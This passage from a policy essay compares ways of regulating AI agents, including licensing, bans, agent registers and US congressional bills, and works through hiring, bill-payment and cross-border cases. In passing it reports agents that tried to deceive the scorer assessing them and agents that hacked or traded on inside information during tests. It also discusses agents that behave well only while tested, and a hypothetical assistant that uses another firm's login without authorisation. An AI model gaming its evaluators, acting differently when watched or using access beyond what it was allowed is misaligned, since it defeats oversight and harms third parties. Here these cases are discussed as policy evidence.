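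Most of the models in the institute's original test took no unauthorised action, so it is possible to train a capable model that mostly stays within its limits, at least under those conditions. But all of these tests involve obvious wrongs such as hacking and insider trading, so they don't show whether an agent would follow routine laws on wages, tax or record-keeping, which matter more to a shop.

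### Licences and bans

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, a 2024 paper in *Science* by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, proposes banning some "long-term planning agents", which choose the plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. If developers reward such an agent for reaching its goal, and it is capable enough, it would have a reason to stop people from interfering with the reward. Cohen and colleagues argue that tests can't rule this out, because an agent that recognises a safe test can behave well until the test ends, and a test realistic enough to fool the agent might let it do real harm. They want governments to estimate the resources needed to build a dangerously capable agent of this kind, require developers to report what they are building, and forbid development beyond that level of resources.

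Events since then support part of this argument. In the Hugging Face attack, agents tried to find out how the scorer worked and to deceive it. Developers also now train models by rewarding results on long tasks, which makes their products more like the agents the paper describes. But the tests of 2026 revealed serious misconduct, so they clearly have some value. Regulators can learn a lot from a bad result, though a good one may show only that the agent behaved well that day. The threshold remains a problem because the resources needed for a given ability fall as methods improve.

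*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, then at Hugging Face, ranks systems by how much control people give up. The highest level, full autonomy, is an agent that writes and runs its own code without human constraints. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people discovered the error by checking other sources. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level, and that the benefits of full autonomy don't justify it.

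Their description of the highest level is already outdated. Programming is now the most common work for agents, so a ban on every agent that runs its own code would remove ordinary products from sale. The words "without human constraints" could narrow the ban, but its scope would then depend on which constraints count. A coding agent in a sealed environment is also less dangerous than an agent that writes no code but can spend a company's money.

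Licensing is a milder option, and financial regulation shows how it can work for agents. In the UK, carrying on a regulated financial activity without authorisation is a crime, and the FCA can withdraw a firm's permission. The licence depends on the activity, so the FCA doesn't need a definition of "agent". A legislature could extend this beyond finance, for instance by requiring a licence for any company whose software can spend other people's money unattended.

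### The approaches in three cases

A payment agent and an agent that works across borders raise different problems from the hiring example. Suppose 500,000 British households use an agent to pay their bills. After a faulty update, the agent pays one of each household's bills a day late every month, and the supplier adds a £3 fee. Together the households lose £18 million a year, but each loses only £36.

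In the other case, a German garage uses an assistant made in Singapore to buy spare parts. An American wholesaler shows its prices only to registered dealers. The assistant finds another garage's login in an old email, uses it to see the prices, and places an order.

The table treats each approach as the only one in force. The extended AI law follows the EU's AI Act, and the agent category includes a register and mandatory logs.

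| Case | Approach | Who acts | When | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Existing law | Employment court or data protection authority | After an applicant complains | Bias that no applicant notices; the second account |
| Hiring | Extended AI law | The provider first, then a market surveillance authority | Before sale, and after a serious incident | The second account; misdirected wages |
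| Hiring | Agent category | Registrar | At registration, and when logs show a problem | Unfair rankings, unless other laws cover them |
| Hiring | Licences or bans | Licensing body | Before use in recruitment | A general assistant whose maker never mentioned hiring |
| Late bills | Existing law | CMA; FCA if the service needs authorisation | Usually after enough complaints | Fees that customers don't notice |
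| Late bills | Extended AI law | Probably nobody | No fixed point | The fees, because paying bills is not a high-risk use |
| Late bills | Agent category | Registrar | When an inspector compares logs | Refunds, unless the law provides for them |
| Late bills | Licences or bans | FCA | Before launch, and by withdrawing permission | A maker that says it sells only software |
| Borders | Existing law | American court or prosecutor | After the wholesaler discovers the login | Access that nobody intended; records held abroad |
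| Borders | Extended AI law | German authority | If it learns of a breach of the Act | The wholesaler's loss |
| Borders | Agent category | Each country's registrar | At each registration | Countries without a register |
| Borders | Licences or bans | German licensing body | Before sale in Germany | Software downloaded from abroad |

Existing law handles the payment case better than the small size of each loss might suggest. The CMA's guidance requires the company to correct the fault quickly once it notices a problem, and the CMA can act for all the customers together. In the United States, under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can count as substantial injury. The fine may still be too small. If the company has a turnover of £20 million, the maximum fine of 10% is £2 million, a ninth of what its customers lose in a year, so compensation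 would matter more than the penalty.

A customer's bank would not help much. British payment rules generally require a bank to refund payments the customer didn't authorise, but these households authorised the agent to pay their bills. It paid the right companies, and the loss came from a fee.

The garage case is the hardest under every approach. American hacking law requires intentional access, as Paul Ohm told the Senate, and the garage owner asked only for parts. The reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity* might make the owner, as the user, the person who entered the wholesaler's computers, even though the owner knew nothing about the login. If the assistant ran on its maker's servers, a court might instead ask whether the maker entered them. The log that could settle the question would be in Singapore, where the maker may have no legal duty to keep it.

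### What the approaches cost

Relying on existing law costs small companies money. A five-person start-up that sells an AI retail assistant in Britain may have to read guidance from four regulators and pay a lawyer to tell it whether it needs authorisation. A single agent law could be cheaper for that company if it gave a clear answer, even if its duties were stricter. It would be more expensive if it were added to the existing rules instead of replacing them.

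Large companies can afford either, and they may gain from rules that keep competitors out. Ferguson has warned against letting established AI companies design their own regulation. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to development. Supporters with mixed motives can still be right about a proposal, but his suspicion is a reason to check who would bear its cost. Regulators could limit the heaviest duties to agents with access to many people's money or accounts, whatever the size of the company that built them.

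Laws about a particular technology can also go out of date before they take effect. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during negotiations. The AI AGENT Act assumes that platforms will give agents a separate interface, but agents that use a browser may not need one. A statute can leave technical definitions to an agency that updates them every year, as the AI Kill Switch Act would, but companies then have to plan around rules that may change before their products are ready.

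Federal and state rules can also conflict. An FTC policy statement proposed in July 2026 warns developers that they could violate federal consumer law if they change a model's output to comply with a state AI law without clearly disclosing the change. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) describes this as a growing legal risk for developers. The conflict looks manageable, since a company that adjusts its rankings of applicants to satisfy a state's rule on bias could probably comply with both state and federal law by telling its customers about the change.

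The divergence between Britain and the EU may be more expensive. Ashurst expects it to affect the compliance strategy of companies that operate in both. The maker of the shop owner's assistant could sell it in London after ordinary testing, but from December 2027 would need a conformity assessment to sell the same version in Dublin. The maker might build everything to the EU's standard or remove the ranking function for Irish customers. A small maker is more likely to remove the function or stay out of the EU.

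### The outlook in Congress

The Stop Rogue AI Act and the other agent bills now before the US Congress will lapse in early January 2027 unless they pass first. Democrats won control of the next Congress in the November elections, which should make it easier to get House hearings and votes on bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act, whose lead sponsor is Democrat Ted Lieu.

Getting an agent law signed will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so any agent law will need Republican support, which several of the bills already have. But the administration's position, as Ferguson expressed it in September, is that existing laws should be tried first. Around the same time, leading AI developers made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC to hold them to those promises. Opponents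 of a new law can argue that Congress should wait to see whether the promises and the FTC's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR produce results.

The Stop Rogue AI Act probably has the best chance of passing among the bills on agents, because it would have NIST write standards and would put most of the pressure on federal agencies and contractors. The AI AGENT Act has more opponents and needs more money, because it would impose duties on the largest online platforms and give the FTC a register to run. New penalties for developers whose agents hack other companies have a chance somewhere between the two. Senators from both parties have supported the idea, and another incident like the one at Hugging Face could speed its passage.

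Any of these bills could also become part of a larger bargain over state laws. Companies want one federal rule in place of many state ones, and supporters of agent legislation could agree to that in exchange for logs, incident reports or a power to order a halt. But if Congress barred new state rules and passed only voluntary standards in return, the shop owner's applicants could have less protection than some states might otherwise have given them.
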